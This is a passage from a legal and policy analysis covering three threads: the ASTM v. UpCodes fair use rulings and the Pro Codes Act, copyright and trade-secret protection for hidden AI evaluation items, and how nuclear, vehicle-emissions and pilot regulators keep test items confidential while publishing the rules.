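ASTM had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to take the standards down while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and the Third Circuit had to decide only whether the judge was wrong to think that ASTM would probably lose. It upheld the refusal without finally deciding whether UpCodes's copying was fair use or ruling on the company's other defences.

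The judges followed the D.C. Circuit on the purpose of the copying. UpCodes posts only editions that are in force as law. ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards since the 2018 building code cited them, and UpCodes still showed the old versions. Visitors choose a city or state and see the standard with any local amendments. ASTM objected that UpCodes had changed nothing in the text, but the court held that a copy can serve a different purpose even if the words are the same. It contrasted UpCodes with the Internet Archive, which in a 2024 case had lent out free digital copies of publishers' books for the same purpose as the originals, to let people read them.

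The court found that UpCodes's customers pay for its tools, not for the standards. Free standards probably attract some visitors who later subscribe, but the evidence did not show how many. The judges concluded that UpCodes's profit motive did little to help either ASTM or UpCodes, and that the difference in purpose outweighed it.

The amount copied also favoured UpCodes. The court used ASTM A252, a standard for steel pipe piles, to show why a reader may need even the parts that ASTM labels non-mandatory. The binding text says that a pipe's wall may be at most 12.5 percent thinner than its nominal thickness. An appendix lists the resulting minimum for each size, such as 0.4375 inches for a nominal half-inch wall. A reader could calculate these minimums, so the example is slightly weaker than the court suggested, but an inspector on a building site would probably use the table.

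### The dispute about market harm

In the UpCodes case, the trial judge and the Third Circuit both found the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market, equivocal, but for different reasons. The trial judge found that the free copies were an effective substitute for ASTM's, but thought that ASTM might have other reasons to keep writing standards. The Third Circuit accepted that the free copies could replace purchases of the ten standards, but doubted that this would do much damage to the wider market for technical standards. On the evidence so far, it said, the likely harm "appears limited".

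ASTM gets about 70 percent of its revenue from selling standards, but the court had no figure for the share that comes from standards incorporated into law. ASTM showed that some people who viewed the ten standards on UpCodes were subscribers or shared an email domain with one, but not that any of them had cancelled. UpCodes had evidence that sales of the individual standards fell sharply once ASTM issued newer versions, which suggested there was little market left to harm.

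The opinion discusses this substitution at length, although the Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* unfairly says that the court ignored it. The Alliance represents copyright owners, and its title refers to a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince. A better criticism is that UpCodes had the burden of proving its use was fair, which the Supreme Court has warned is difficult without favourable evidence about the market. If nobody knew how much ASTM earned from incorporated standards, the lack of evidence could have counted against UpCodes instead of leaving the market factor neutral.

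Evidence from a trial could change the result. ASTM sells a package of more than 2,300 standards that building codes refer to, and the court said it needed to know more about whether UpCodes competes with that package. The judges recognised that a serious loss of income could leave ASTM unable to write good standards, which would also harm the public.

A federal court in California had already been more sceptical of UpCodes. NFPA sued over its electrical and fire safety codes, which are free to read on its website but cost money to print or download. The judge refused to rule for UpCodes without a trial, finding that its use was commercial and at most "minimally transformative", and that UpCodes had not shown that its use caused no market harm. The parties settled before trial. The Third Circuit gave this case little weight, partly because the California judge had to view the evidence in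 the light most favourable to NFPA.

The Third Circuit has since rejected a fair use defense for commercial copying. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had sued a start-up called ROSS Intelligence for training an AI search tool on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points in court decisions. On April 27, 2026, the court ordered both sides in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) to explain whether the UpCodes ruling affected their dispute. In September, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) held that copyright protects the headnotes, and that ROSS's use was not fair because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used them for a highly similar purpose. Judge Restrepo, who wrote the UpCodes opinion, was on both panels. The headnotes were private commentary that no government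 had adopted as law, so ROSS could not say that it had copied them in order to publish the law.

The UpCodes ruling appears to stand. Law360's running news list for the case, *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes, Inc. et al*, had no entry after the April decision as of mid-June 2026, and there is no public sign of a rehearing or Supreme Court review since.

### How the rulings would apply to one ASTM method

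The volunteer who scanned D5504-20 now has a good case, though small differences in the facts would change the answer. The conclusions below are legal analysis, since no court has ruled on this method.

| Who copies what | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A non-profit site posts the 2020 edition that EPA cites | Fair use | Very close to the D.C. Circuit case |
| A company posts it for free and sells software tools beside it | Probably fair use | Close to the UpCodes case, which was only a preliminary ruling |
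| A company sells copies for less than ASTM does | Doubtful outside the Fifth Circuit | It profits directly from the text, as UpCodes did not |
| Anyone posts a later edition before EPA cites it | Probably infringement | The later edition is not law |
| Anyone posts another ASTM standard that D5504-20 mentions in passing | Doubtful | A bare mention may not make the text law |

The last row comes from a footnote in the UpCodes opinion. The judges said they were not allowing UpCodes to copy every standard that the building code "merely referenced". How much of a standard becomes law depends on how the code refers to it.

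ASTM would also have a stronger argument about market harm for a newly incorporated method than it had for the ten building standards, which were mostly out of date and would have had few buyers. Just after an agency cites a standard, the edition in the law is often the one the publisher still sells, so a free copy could reduce ASTM's sales just as the rule creates new customers. The evidence before the D.C. Circuit covered many standards over several years, so it is a better guide to the average standard than to a popular new one.

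EPA lets turbine owners choose among several methods, so ASTM might also argue that no one has to use D5504-20. That argument seems weak, because an owner who chooses D5504-20 has to follow it to comply.

### The Pro Codes Act

Congress has considered replacing some of this case law with a statute. The U.S. Senate's *Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes Act of 2026* (2026), known as the Pro Codes Act (S. 4145), and a similar House bill from June 2025 (H.R. 4072) would both preserve copyright in standards incorporated into federal, state or local law. A standard that was under copyright when written would keep it, provided the standards body put the incorporated text online for anyone to read for free.

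Under the Senate bill, the free copy must be on a public website that people with disabilities can use, with a searchable table of contents and index, or something equivalent. The standards body must post it within "a reasonable period of time" after learning of the incorporation. It can require readers to open an account and accept terms of service, as long as it charges nothing and does not use their personal information without consent. It does not have to let them print, download or share the text.

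Some of the drafting favours the owners. Anyone who claims that a standards body has not met the conditions has to prove it, and the bill does not define a reasonable period or state how long the text must stay online. The wording implies but does not state that an owner whose free copy disappears would lose the bill's protection and have to rely on existing case law. The protection is for organisations that write standards by consensus, with the openness, balance and appeals that Circular A-119 describes, so a company that wrote a document on its own would have trouble claiming it.

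The bill would overturn *Veeck* for standards that meet its conditions, but according to the Congressional Research Service it would not directly affect fair use, or arguments based on free speech and due process. Public.Resource.Org and UpCodes could therefore keep making the fair use defence that has been winning, but they might find it harder. Both appeals courts counted free access to the law as a public benefit of unauthorised copies, and that benefit shrinks if the publisher already offers a free copy. The copies would still let people print, download, annotate and search across many standards, but that is a less compelling benefit than free access to law that is otherwise behind a paywall.

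The House Judiciary Committee approved an earlier version of the bill in 2024, but that July it fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed to pass the full House under a fast-track procedure. Darrell Issa, a Republican, and Deborah Ross, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 4072 the next year. Another House bill, H.R. 4009, adds a study of what governments spend on access to incorporated standards. Senators John Cornyn, Chris Coons, Mazie Hirono and Thom Tillis, two from each party, introduced S. 4145 on March 19, 2026. A House subcommittee held a hearing on H.R. 4072 on April 21. Congress Docket's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial tracker, showed only a referral to the Judiciary Committee for the Senate bill as of early June, and neither chamber appears to have voted since. These bills will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

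### Who supports the bill and who opposes it

NFPA is one of the bill's main supporters. In written testimony for the April hearing, Pauley (2026) described a partnership between standards bodies and governments that has worked for more than a century. NFPA and similar bodies argue that they could not continue if their standards lost copyright when adopted into law, because they depend on sales. NFPA already lets people read its codes for free online, so it would have to do little more to comply with the bill.

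The Copyright Alliance made a similar case. Its head, Kupferschmid, told the subcommittee that the problem was how to keep high-quality codes coming while promoting public access to them. He has warned of a "grave risk" that the organisations will no longer be able to produce them.

The market evidence in the two fair use cases only modestly supports this warning, but it covers copying by just one non-profit site and one start-up. If large legal databases began copying every incorporated standard as soon as it became law, the losses could be much greater. In *IBR and Fair Use*, the lawyers Gesmer and Updegrove (2026) say they think the courts have underestimated this threat. They have called for legislation since the D.C. Circuit's ruling, though they want Congress to fix parts of the bill.

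*Library Copyright Alliance Testifies Against Pro Codes Act* summarises the April testimony of Jonathan Band, the lawyer for a coalition of library associations. Band argued that government edicts at every level belong to the public, and that the bill would reverse this by confirming private ownership of standards that have become law. He also argued that it would write the industry's read-only websites into statute, making it harder for libraries to provide the law to their readers.

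The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, argues that nobody should control who can read and share the law. It and other critics expect standards bodies to offer a limited free version and a better version that people must pay for, and to require personal details before anyone can read either. The Senate bill restricts the use of those details but still lets publishers collect them. A journalist who wanted to quote a standard in full, or a tenants' group that wanted to print the fire rules for its building, would need the publisher's permission or a fair use defence.

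In *An Updated Pro Codes Act*, Jarratt (2025) takes a position between the two camps, accepting the basic exchange of copyright for free access but proposing that Congress strengthen the public's side of it.

The bill also has opponents who think it protects copyright too little. IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats to Standards* (2026) reported their warnings soon after the Senate bill appeared. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which publishes a widely adopted code for boilers and pressure vessels, opposes the bill because it would weaken owners' rights. *SDOs, Copyright, and the Threat of Surreptitious Compulsory Licensing*, from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research group, argues in more detail that the bill would take away an owner's usual right to decide whether to give a work away. A government could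 require the owner to do so by citing the standard, even if its author had not asked for the citation. The ICLE compares this to a compulsory licence, which lets others use a work without the owner's agreement, except that here the owner would be paid nothing.

The harm from that would depend on an organisation's customers. NFPA's electricians and builders would probably still buy copies to mark up, but an organisation with a few hundred customers who each consult one page of a standard might lose most of its income, and the bill treats both organisations the same way.

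Congress would find it hard to satisfy all these critics. If it required publishers to allow printing and downloading, libraries would object less, but ASME and the International Center for Law and Economics would object more. Making the free copy optional would have the opposite effect. Strauss's idea that the government pay could ease the conflict. The Congressional Research Service describes one scheme in which the government would pay a fixed royalty whenever it incorporated a standard, and the copyright would then end or shrink. In another, groups such as Public.Resource.Org could post any incorporated standard if they paid a royalty set by law. A charity that now relies on fair use pays nothing, so it would probably see the second scheme as a step backwards.

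## What copyright and trade secrecy protect in an AI evaluation

The rulings for Public.Resource.Org and UpCodes concerned standards that their publishers sell to anyone. A laboratory that writes an AI test may not want to sell it, and one leak could harm the laboratory more than thousands of free copies would harm ASTM.

Besides copyright, the laboratory can rely on trade secret law, which lets it act against people who take or leak valuable information it has tried to keep confidential. This protection lasts only while the information stays secret.

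### What protects each part of a protocol

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". An AI test contains a lot of procedure, so copyright covers less of it than its owner might expect. Copyright would protect the four parts of the pathogen test to different degrees.

- **Method.** Copyright covers the document that describes the method, and the code that runs it, but not the steps. Another laboratory could send each request five times with the safeguards off and describe the procedure in its own words.
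- **Test items.** The 200 requests have the strongest claim to copyright. They are also the part most worth keeping as a trade secret.
- **Scoring rule.** Anyone may use the rule that two of three biologists must agree. A long marking guide with worked examples would have copyright in its wording, and the laboratory could keep it secret.
- **Threshold.** Nobody can own "1 percent or less", and it stops being secret when an agency prints it in a rule.

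An agency that likes a private method can therefore write its own description and avoid paying for a licence. This takes expert staff, and laboratories that are used to the original may not get comparable results from the rewritten version.

Copyright in test items is disputed. *Exams©* notes that opinions from the Third, Seventh and Eighth Circuits support copyright in exam questions, but its author is "highly skeptical" because such questions do not exist to convey information. Very short requests are also harder to protect, since copyright does not cover short phrases. A request that describes an imagined user, a set of equipment and a failed experiment would have a better claim.

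Copyright would also do little against a leaker who described the requests without copying them, even though developers could train on the descriptions. But it does cover some imitations. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes exams for new lawyers, has successfully used copyright against people offering questions "substantially similar" to its own, according to The Bar Examiner's *Test Security*.

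Trade secret law protects the information itself, even if a leaker rewords it, but an owner loses the secret by telling people who have no duty to keep it confidential. Running an AI test creates this risk because the testing laboratory sends all 200 requests to the developer's computers. The laboratory needs a contract that forbids the developer from storing the requests or showing them to its training staff.

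Anyone may copy NIST AI 800-2, because federal employees' work has no US copyright. Hidden test items written by CAISI's own staff would also have none. If those items appeared on a website, CAISI could not send a copyright notice to have them removed, as a private laboratory could. Items written by a contractor can be copyrighted, and the government may own the copyright if the contractor transfers it.

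### What the licences of AI benchmarks allow

Many benchmark authors have already given up most of their control by releasing their work under permissive licences. The MIT licence, a common software licence, lets anyone copy, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice. Creative Commons Attribution grants similar rights if users credit the author.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Licence or owner | What remains hidden |
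|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge in 57 subjects | MIT | Nothing |
| WMDP | Knowledge related to weapons | MIT | Sensitive information that the authors removed |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Creative Commons Attribution | Nothing, but users agree not to post the questions online |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | MIT | A private set for detecting overfitting |
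| AILuminate | Unacceptable chatbot answers | Creative Commons Attribution for 1,200 practice prompts | The official prompts |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned | Nearly all the problems |

MMLU has an MIT licence, so an agency could incorporate it, put a full copy in the docket and let anyone republish it without asking its creators. The only remaining copyright problem would be material that those creators did not own. SWE-bench, a test of programming skill, also has an MIT licence, but it draws its tasks from 12 open-source projects that have their own licences.

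The benchmarks in the table with the most permissive licences are also the ones whose questions have had the most chance to enter training data. GPQA can be reused, but it comes with a request that users keep the questions off the open web. Printing the questions in a federal rule would defeat that request, even if the licence permitted it.

### How copyright law treats secret exams

Copyright exists without registration, but American owners generally have to register a work before they can sue. To register, they normally deposit a complete copy with the Copyright Office, where the public can inspect it, which would be nearly as bad as a leak for an exam that reuses its questions.

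The Office therefore made special rules for "secure tests", which the Seventh Circuit upheld in *National Conference of Bar Examiners v. Multistate Legal Studies, Inc.* (1982). Multistate Legal Studies ran bar exam preparation courses and advertised what it claimed were 120 questions reconstructed from the July 1978 exam. When the examiners sued, the company argued that their copyright was invalid because the registration hid the work from the public. Judge Swygert's opinion rejected this argument because Congress had let the Office accept "identifying material" instead of a full copy, and the purpose of the deposit was not to disclose works to the public. The court did not decide whether the reconstructed questions infringed, because the examiners had already dropped that claim.

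An agency could not use the Seventh Circuit's ruling on copyright deposits to justify a sealed copy at the Office of the Federal Register (OFR). OFR keeps its copy so that people can read what binds them, and the court found that the deposits do not serve that purpose.

To register a secure test with the U.S. Copyright Office, an applicant currently uploads a redacted copy, and an examiner looks at the full test, usually by video call. The Office keeps only the redacted version. Its *Copyright Registration of Secure Tests and Test Items* describes one redaction method that hides all but the first four and last four characters of a question.

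The pathogen test would probably not qualify as a secure test. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Secure tests*, the regulation that defines the category, requires supervised testing on scheduled dates at a place where "test takers are physically assembled at the same time", which does not happen when an AI model takes a test. Its exception for online tests covers only those that people normally took at test centres before May 8, 2020. Storing the questions in a database does not help, because the Office registers groups of items only if the owner prepared them for a secure test. A human uplift study comes closer to qualifying, since people may attempt its tasks in a supervised room.

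The laboratory would still have copyright in the requests. But to sue a leaker for infringement, it would have to deposit them in full or persuade the Copyright Office to grant special relief. The Office lets software owners black out trade secrets in the code they deposit, so the laboratory could protect its grading program more easily than its requests.

### If someone posts the pathogen test online

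Suppose OFR approves the whole protocol, including the 200 requests, despite the obstacles in part 51. The laboratory wants to keep the requests off the internet, but a volunteer posts the full text online. No court has decided a case like this, so this analysis draws on the two recent appeals court rulings on standards and on older cases about leaked exams.

The volunteer's purpose, like Public.Resource.Org's, would be to publish the law for free, so this factor would favour fair use. That support would be weaker if the agency had incorporated only the method and the volunteer had posted leaked requests, because the requests would not be law. The volunteer would then have to defend the posting as criticism of the test.

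The D.C. Circuit considered the nature of the work and put incorporated standards at the edge of copyright because they are factual and have legal force. In *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Cuomo* (1991), the Second Circuit considered a New York law that required test sponsors to file their questions and answers as public records. It thought that the secrecy and creativity of the MCAT, the admission test for medical schools, favoured the exam's owner. The requests in the pathogen test would be written like the MCAT but have the legal effect of an ASTM standard.

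The volunteer copied everything, which is reasonable if everything is binding. For requests that have not been incorporated into regulation, a closer precedent is *Chicago Board of Education v. Substance, Inc* (2003). The school system sued George Schmidt, a teacher who thought its exams were bad and printed six of them in a newspaper he edited. Judge Posner wrote that a critic may copy what is reasonably necessary to make the criticism effective, which is sometimes an entire work. Schmidt lost because he never explained why he needed to print whole exams, including questions he had no complaint about. A biologist who thought the pathogen test neglected a family of viruses could probably quote several of its 200 requests to prove it, but not all of them.

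Hidden tests differ most from building standards in how publication harms the owner. ASTM's sales rose while Public.Resource.Org was giving away ASTM's standards, and reading a free copy doesn't make a standard less useful. A hidden test has no sales to lose, but harm to a work's "value" also counts under the statute. Posner saw "no analytical difference" between undercutting a work with cheap copies and ruining a test for reuse.

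Chicago's lawyer said the leak cost $400,000 and delayed the pilot programme by a year, Education Week (2004) reported. The trial court awarded the district only $500 of the $1.4 million it had asked for. A lawsuit might therefore prevent another leak but recover little of what the first one cost.

The Second Circuit was less sure that disclosure ruins a test. New York's expert, Walter Haney, cited a study of an English-language exam that predicted the effect of disclosure would become negligible as more old tests became available. He also described statistical ways to correct scores if the MCAT reused published questions. The judges sent the case back to the trial court to resolve the dispute. They thought the test's owner might have to make some accommodation because the state's goals were good.

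That argument is weaker for AI, because a model can absorb far more old questions than a student can. It might work for a very large pool, though. Training a model to refuse 100,000 varied requests for help with a pathogen might lead it to refuse most such requests, which is what the agency wants, but training it on 200 would be much weaker evidence that it does.

The volunteer's best reply is that people must be able to read a text that binds them. To protect the test, a court would have to keep part of the law off the internet at the request of the test's private owner. Neither of the recent appeals courts had to weigh free access to the law against the loss of the text's usefulness.

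I'd expect that argument to win if the 200 requests were themselves law.

The case against the laboratory's copyright would be much weaker if the agency incorporated a well-specified method and used the test items only as a sample, because the public could then read every duty the rule imposes. The copyright would therefore be at greatest risk if the agency incorporated the test items themselves.

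### The Pro Codes Act and hidden tests

The Pro Codes Act is based on the assumption that reading a standard does its owner little harm. The Senate bill's findings state that read-only access informs the public without significantly interfering with sales. But when the standard is a hidden test, letting people read it harms the owner. The bill lets owners require an account, so a laboratory could ban automated copying in its terms of service, but one user who broke the terms could pass the test's requests to everyone else.

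The bill requires free access only to the portions that a law incorporates. If a regulation incorporated only the method and scoring rule, the laboratory could post those, keep the requests hidden and still qualify under the bill. If the regulation incorporated the requests too, the laboratory would have to choose between posting them and relying on existing case law.

The bill defines incorporation more broadly than OFR does. A standard counts as incorporated if a federal, state or local law "references all or part" of it without copying the text. A state law that mentioned an AI test could therefore count as incorporating it without any federal approval. Few AI tests would qualify under the bill, because its consensus requirement rules out a single evaluator such as METR.

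### Whether publishing a secret test is a taking

An agency might obtain a laboratory's test items in confidence and later want to publish them, or Congress might order it to. The laboratory could then claim that the government had taken its property and owed it compensation.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to EPA to register its pesticides. A 1978 law allowed EPA to disclose much of this data and use it to judge competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets recognised by state law are property under the Takings Clause. Whether disclosure was a taking depended largely on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data.

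| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about secrecy | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | An explicit guarantee for trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| After September 30, 1978 | Notice that EPA could disclose | No |

Suppose the laboratory gives an agency its 200 requests in 2027 under a written promise of confidentiality, and in 2029 Congress orders agencies to publish every test they use. The government would probably owe the laboratory compensation for publishing the 2027 requests. If the laboratory submitted new requests in 2030, knowing about the law, it would probably have no claim to compensation for those.

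The Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have blocked EPA, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards. Compensation would not make the laboratory's test secret again, and the laboratory might also struggle to prove how much it had lost. Monsanto's data gave it an advantage over competitors, whereas a non-profit evaluator might be able to show only the cost of replacing the requests.

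An agency would also need legal authority to publish trade secrets, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose them without authorization. The Act applies to formal agency decisions as well as leaks.

The government could instead make disclosure a condition of doing business, for example by requiring developers to publish their own safety tests before they release a model. *Monsanto* supports this because the company chose to submit data in exchange for the right to sell pesticides. The Court narrowed that reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a programme requiring raisin handlers to set aside part of the crop for the government. According to the case summary *Takings Clause*, the Court said that selling produce in interstate commerce is not a special benefit that the government can withhold until the seller gives up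 a constitutional right. It contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. A court would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like raisins or pesticides, and a test of whether the model can help users with pathogens would support the comparison with pesticides.

The Supreme Court may soon say more about when disclosing trade secrets is a taking. A 2018 Oregon law requires drug companies to report price and cost information, and lets the state publish trade secrets when that serves the public interest. The trial court found that this would be a taking, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in August 2025, according to the property law blog inversecondemnation. In its petition to the Supreme Court, the drug industry's trade association, PhRMA (2026), objects that the ruling denies manufacturers any reasonable expectation that their trade secrets will stay secret. PhRMA asks the Court to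 decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack such expectations, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day* (2026).

Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reported in June 2026 that the U.S. Supreme Court had asked the federal government whether to hear *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026). The Court's docket shows that Elon Musk's AI company xAI had already filed a brief in the case. Even if the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands, AI developers could argue that theirs is not a highly regulated industry.

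xAI has a takings claim of its own, against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). An owner of hidden test items could make the same argument. In March 2026 a federal judge found the claim unlikely to succeed as xAI had pleaded it. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that the judge accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found xAI's account of its own too general and abstract.

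The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not ruled by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers the California law modest but the suit worth following because it previews constitutional arguments. The law requires only summaries, so a ruling for California would not establish that a state could demand full test items.

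Even a lawful disclosure requirement can make tests less available. According to the Northern District of New York's decision in *College Entrance Examination Bd. v. Pataki* (1995), after New York passed its law on standardised tests, some sponsors offered fewer test dates there while adding dates nationwide, because they did not want to disclose more exams. A laboratory with other customers could respond to a federal disclosure rule by refusing to let the agency use its test.

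### What an agency could buy or license

An agency can avoid most of these disputes with a contract. What it should buy depends on which part of the protocol it needs.

The agency could pay the laboratory once for the right to publish the text of the method and scoring rule for everyone, much as Strauss proposed for other standards. The price should be modest, because the agency could write its own description if the laboratory asked too much.

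The agency needs control over the test items more than permission to copy them. It could commission new items, take ownership of the copyright, and forbid their writers to sell similar ones to developers. OpenAI's ownership of the FrontierMath problems shows why exclusivity matters. The agency could also license an existing test, but other customers would then hold the same items, and any of them could leak them.

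Federal agencies have an unusual advantage in negotiating over copyright. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498(b), an owner whose work the government copies without permission can sue for compensation but cannot get a court order to stop the copying. Some copying may need no payment. *Whether and Under What Circumstances Government Reproduction of Copyrighted Materials*, from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that government copying would often, but not always, be fair use. It advised agencies negotiating a licence to exclude copying they believe in good faith is already lawful. This advantage doesn't help an agency obtain test items it has never seen, because the owner can decline to hand them over.

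### Whether copyright or secrecy is the first obstacle

Copyright is the first obstacle to incorporating ISO/IEC 42001 and the 42119 series, but payment can remove it because the owner wants people to read the text and disputes only who pays. NIST's guidance and the openly licensed benchmarks raise neither copyright nor trade secrecy problems, so an agency's main concern with them is whether the test still gives meaningful results.

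Secrecy matters more than copyright for AILuminate's official prompts, FrontierMath and the tests that developers run on their own models. Even with a licence to copy every item, an agency could not publish one without spoiling the test. The same is true of the classified cyber benchmark, which may have no copyright if federal employees wrote it.

After test items leak, copyright becomes more useful to their owner than trade secrecy. Trade secret law may still let the owner sue the person who leaked the items, but it gives little help against strangers who find them on a public website. Copyright may then be the only way to get the copies taken down, though a takedown has no effect on models already trained on them.

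## How other regulators publish a rule and hide the test

Some federal agencies already enforce public rules with tests that nobody outside the agency can see in full. The rule states what people must achieve and how officials will judge them, but the agency keeps particular test items confidential. Nuclear plants, car makers and pilots are all regulated this way, though what is kept secret differs in each case.

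### The attack a nuclear plant must be ready for

Nuclear plants must be able to defend themselves against an armed attack. The public text of the regulation, *Purpose and scope* (10 CFR 73.1), describes the attackers in what is called the design basis threat. They are well trained and willing to kill or be killed, and they may have help from an insider. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, and can attack as one group or several, through one or more entry points. Plants must also prepare for truck bombs, boat bombs and cyber attacks.

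The regulation does not give the number of attackers, the size of the bombs or the exact weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the final rule with its preamble, explains that these details are in separate "adversary characteristics documents", which contain classified material or Safeguards Information, a protected category of security information. Readers must have clearance and a need to know. The Commission showed drafts to the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, and to New Jersey and Illinois, but not to the general public.

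The Commission can change the secret documents without another rulemaking if the changes stay within the scope of the public text. It worded that text to leave room for such changes. For example, it replaced "up to and including" with "including" in the description of the attackers' weapons to gain flexibility over the range it could cover.

Some commenters called this secret rulemaking. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered that the public text contains every binding requirement, and that the secret documents are guidance it cannot legally enforce. Industry commenters asked the Commission to incorporate the documents by reference, so that it would have to consult industry about changes. The Commission refused, partly because incorporation "would potentially subject these documents to public disclosure", but it agreed to write an evaluation whenever a new threat led it to change the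 documents.

The claim that the documents are only guidance is hard to accept in full. A plant cannot decide how many guards to hire, or how far away to stop a truck, without some idea of how many attackers and how large a bomb to expect. The Commission approves each plant's security plan and tests it with mock attacks, so a plant that prepared for a weaker enemy probably could not defend its plan by arguing that the documents were optional. The arrangement works mainly because the plants can read the documents.

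People who can't see the confidential details have to argue about the rule without them. Several commenters complained that the rule did not require plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11, 2001. The Commission disagreed, but did not publish the number it had chosen.

### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The Commission had first strengthened the requirements in April 2003 through orders to the plants. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, says it sued over the lack of a proper rulemaking and that the case became moot when the Commission agreed to hold one. Public Citizen then challenged the resulting rule, mainly because it left out attacks from the air.

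In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the Ninth Circuit rejected the challenge. The majority accepted that private guards could not reasonably be expected to fight off an aircraft. It also held that the Commission could rely on other federal agencies to prevent such attacks and on measures at the plants to limit the damage.

The challengers also argued that the Commission had improperly relied on non-public information. The judges rejected this argument in one paragraph. They reasoned that the Atomic Energy Act specifically lets the Commission withhold safeguards information and that the Administrative Procedure Act exempts material protected by another statute. They also quoted a 1968 decision that allowed the agency to use information in its own files. The court did not decide whether the adversary documents were really guidance.

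Judge Thomas agreed with the majority about the secrecy but dissented on air attacks, and his dissent shows how hard it can be to check an agency's conclusions. The Commission said its engineering studies had confirmed that an aircraft was unlikely to both damage a reactor core and release dangerous radiation. Thomas replied that every study available in the record contradicted this, including some the Commission had paid for.

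Because an agency regulating AI could not simply apply the court's reasoning, it would need a statute that let it withhold test items, or would have to fit them into the general exemptions for classified and confidential commercial information.

### The tests that Volkswagen recognised

EPA publishes the laboratory driving cycles it uses to measure car emissions. Each cycle specifies how fast the car must go at every moment while its wheels turn on rollers, so manufacturers can run the official tests themselves while designing a car. The same rules incorporate private engineering standards by reference, such as one on reading a car's diagnostic data.

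Volkswagen exploited the published drive cycles. According to the Justice Department, its engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the US market in 2006. When they realised that they could not meet the stricter limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers, they decided to cheat with software. *Information*, the document charging the engineer James Liang, describes how the software recognised the standard drive cycles in EPA's tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during testing. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

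On September 18, 2015, EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating on diesel emissions tests. A week later, EPA (2015) wrote to manufacturers that they should expect extra tests, which might delay certification and put more miles on the test cars. EPA did not name any of the new test cycles in the letter. Daly and Krisher (2015), in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*, called the changes sweeping, but EPA made no new rule and relied on a power it already had under 40 CFR 86.1809.

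That section prohibits "defeat devices" and lets EPA test any vehicle under conditions reasonably expected in normal use. The duty is public, but EPA does not publish its choice of test. An honest manufacturer does not need to know which test cycle EPA will run, because its emissions controls should work on all of them.

The Code of Federal Regulations gives a formula for temperatures between the cold-weather test and the ordinary one. EPA draws a straight line between the two tests' emission limits, and the point on the line for the temperature it chose is the guideline for the car's emissions. Suppose the carbon monoxide limit were 10 grams per mile at 25 °F and 4 grams at 68 °F. The guideline at 46.5 °F, halfway between, would be 7 grams. EPA could investigate a car that emitted 8 grams, and it would automatically treat a car that emitted 11 grams as having a defeat device, because 11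 is above the cold-weather limit. A manufacturer can calculate the guideline for every temperature in advance without knowing which one EPA will pick.

When EPA investigates, the manufacturer must show that the car does not needlessly weaken its emissions controls in normal driving. EPA can demand test data, calibrations and the algorithms in the car's computer. The hidden test usually starts an inquiry, and its result alone settles the case only if the rule provides for that.

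EPA can deny, suspend or revoke a car's certificate, but it must give its reasons in writing, and the manufacturer can request a hearing (section 86.1848-01, as reproduced by J. J. Keller). If EPA approves the request, it follows the hearing procedure published in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Certification hearings*.

These hidden tests are easier to defend than the private durability tests that the D.C. Circuit rejected in the Ethyl case, because the published cycles still determine whether a car meets the standard limits and the unannounced ones are for detecting cheating.

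### The written test for pilots

Applicants for a US private pilot's licence must pass a written test. The FAA's regulations list the 13 areas of knowledge that the test covers, including weather, navigation charts and collision avoidance. A longer public document, the Airman Certification Standards, breaks these areas into individual topics. The FAA publishes sample questions but keeps the actual test questions secret.

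The FAA used to release its question bank, and candidates could memorise the answers from commercial study guides. This is much the same problem as contamination in an AI test.

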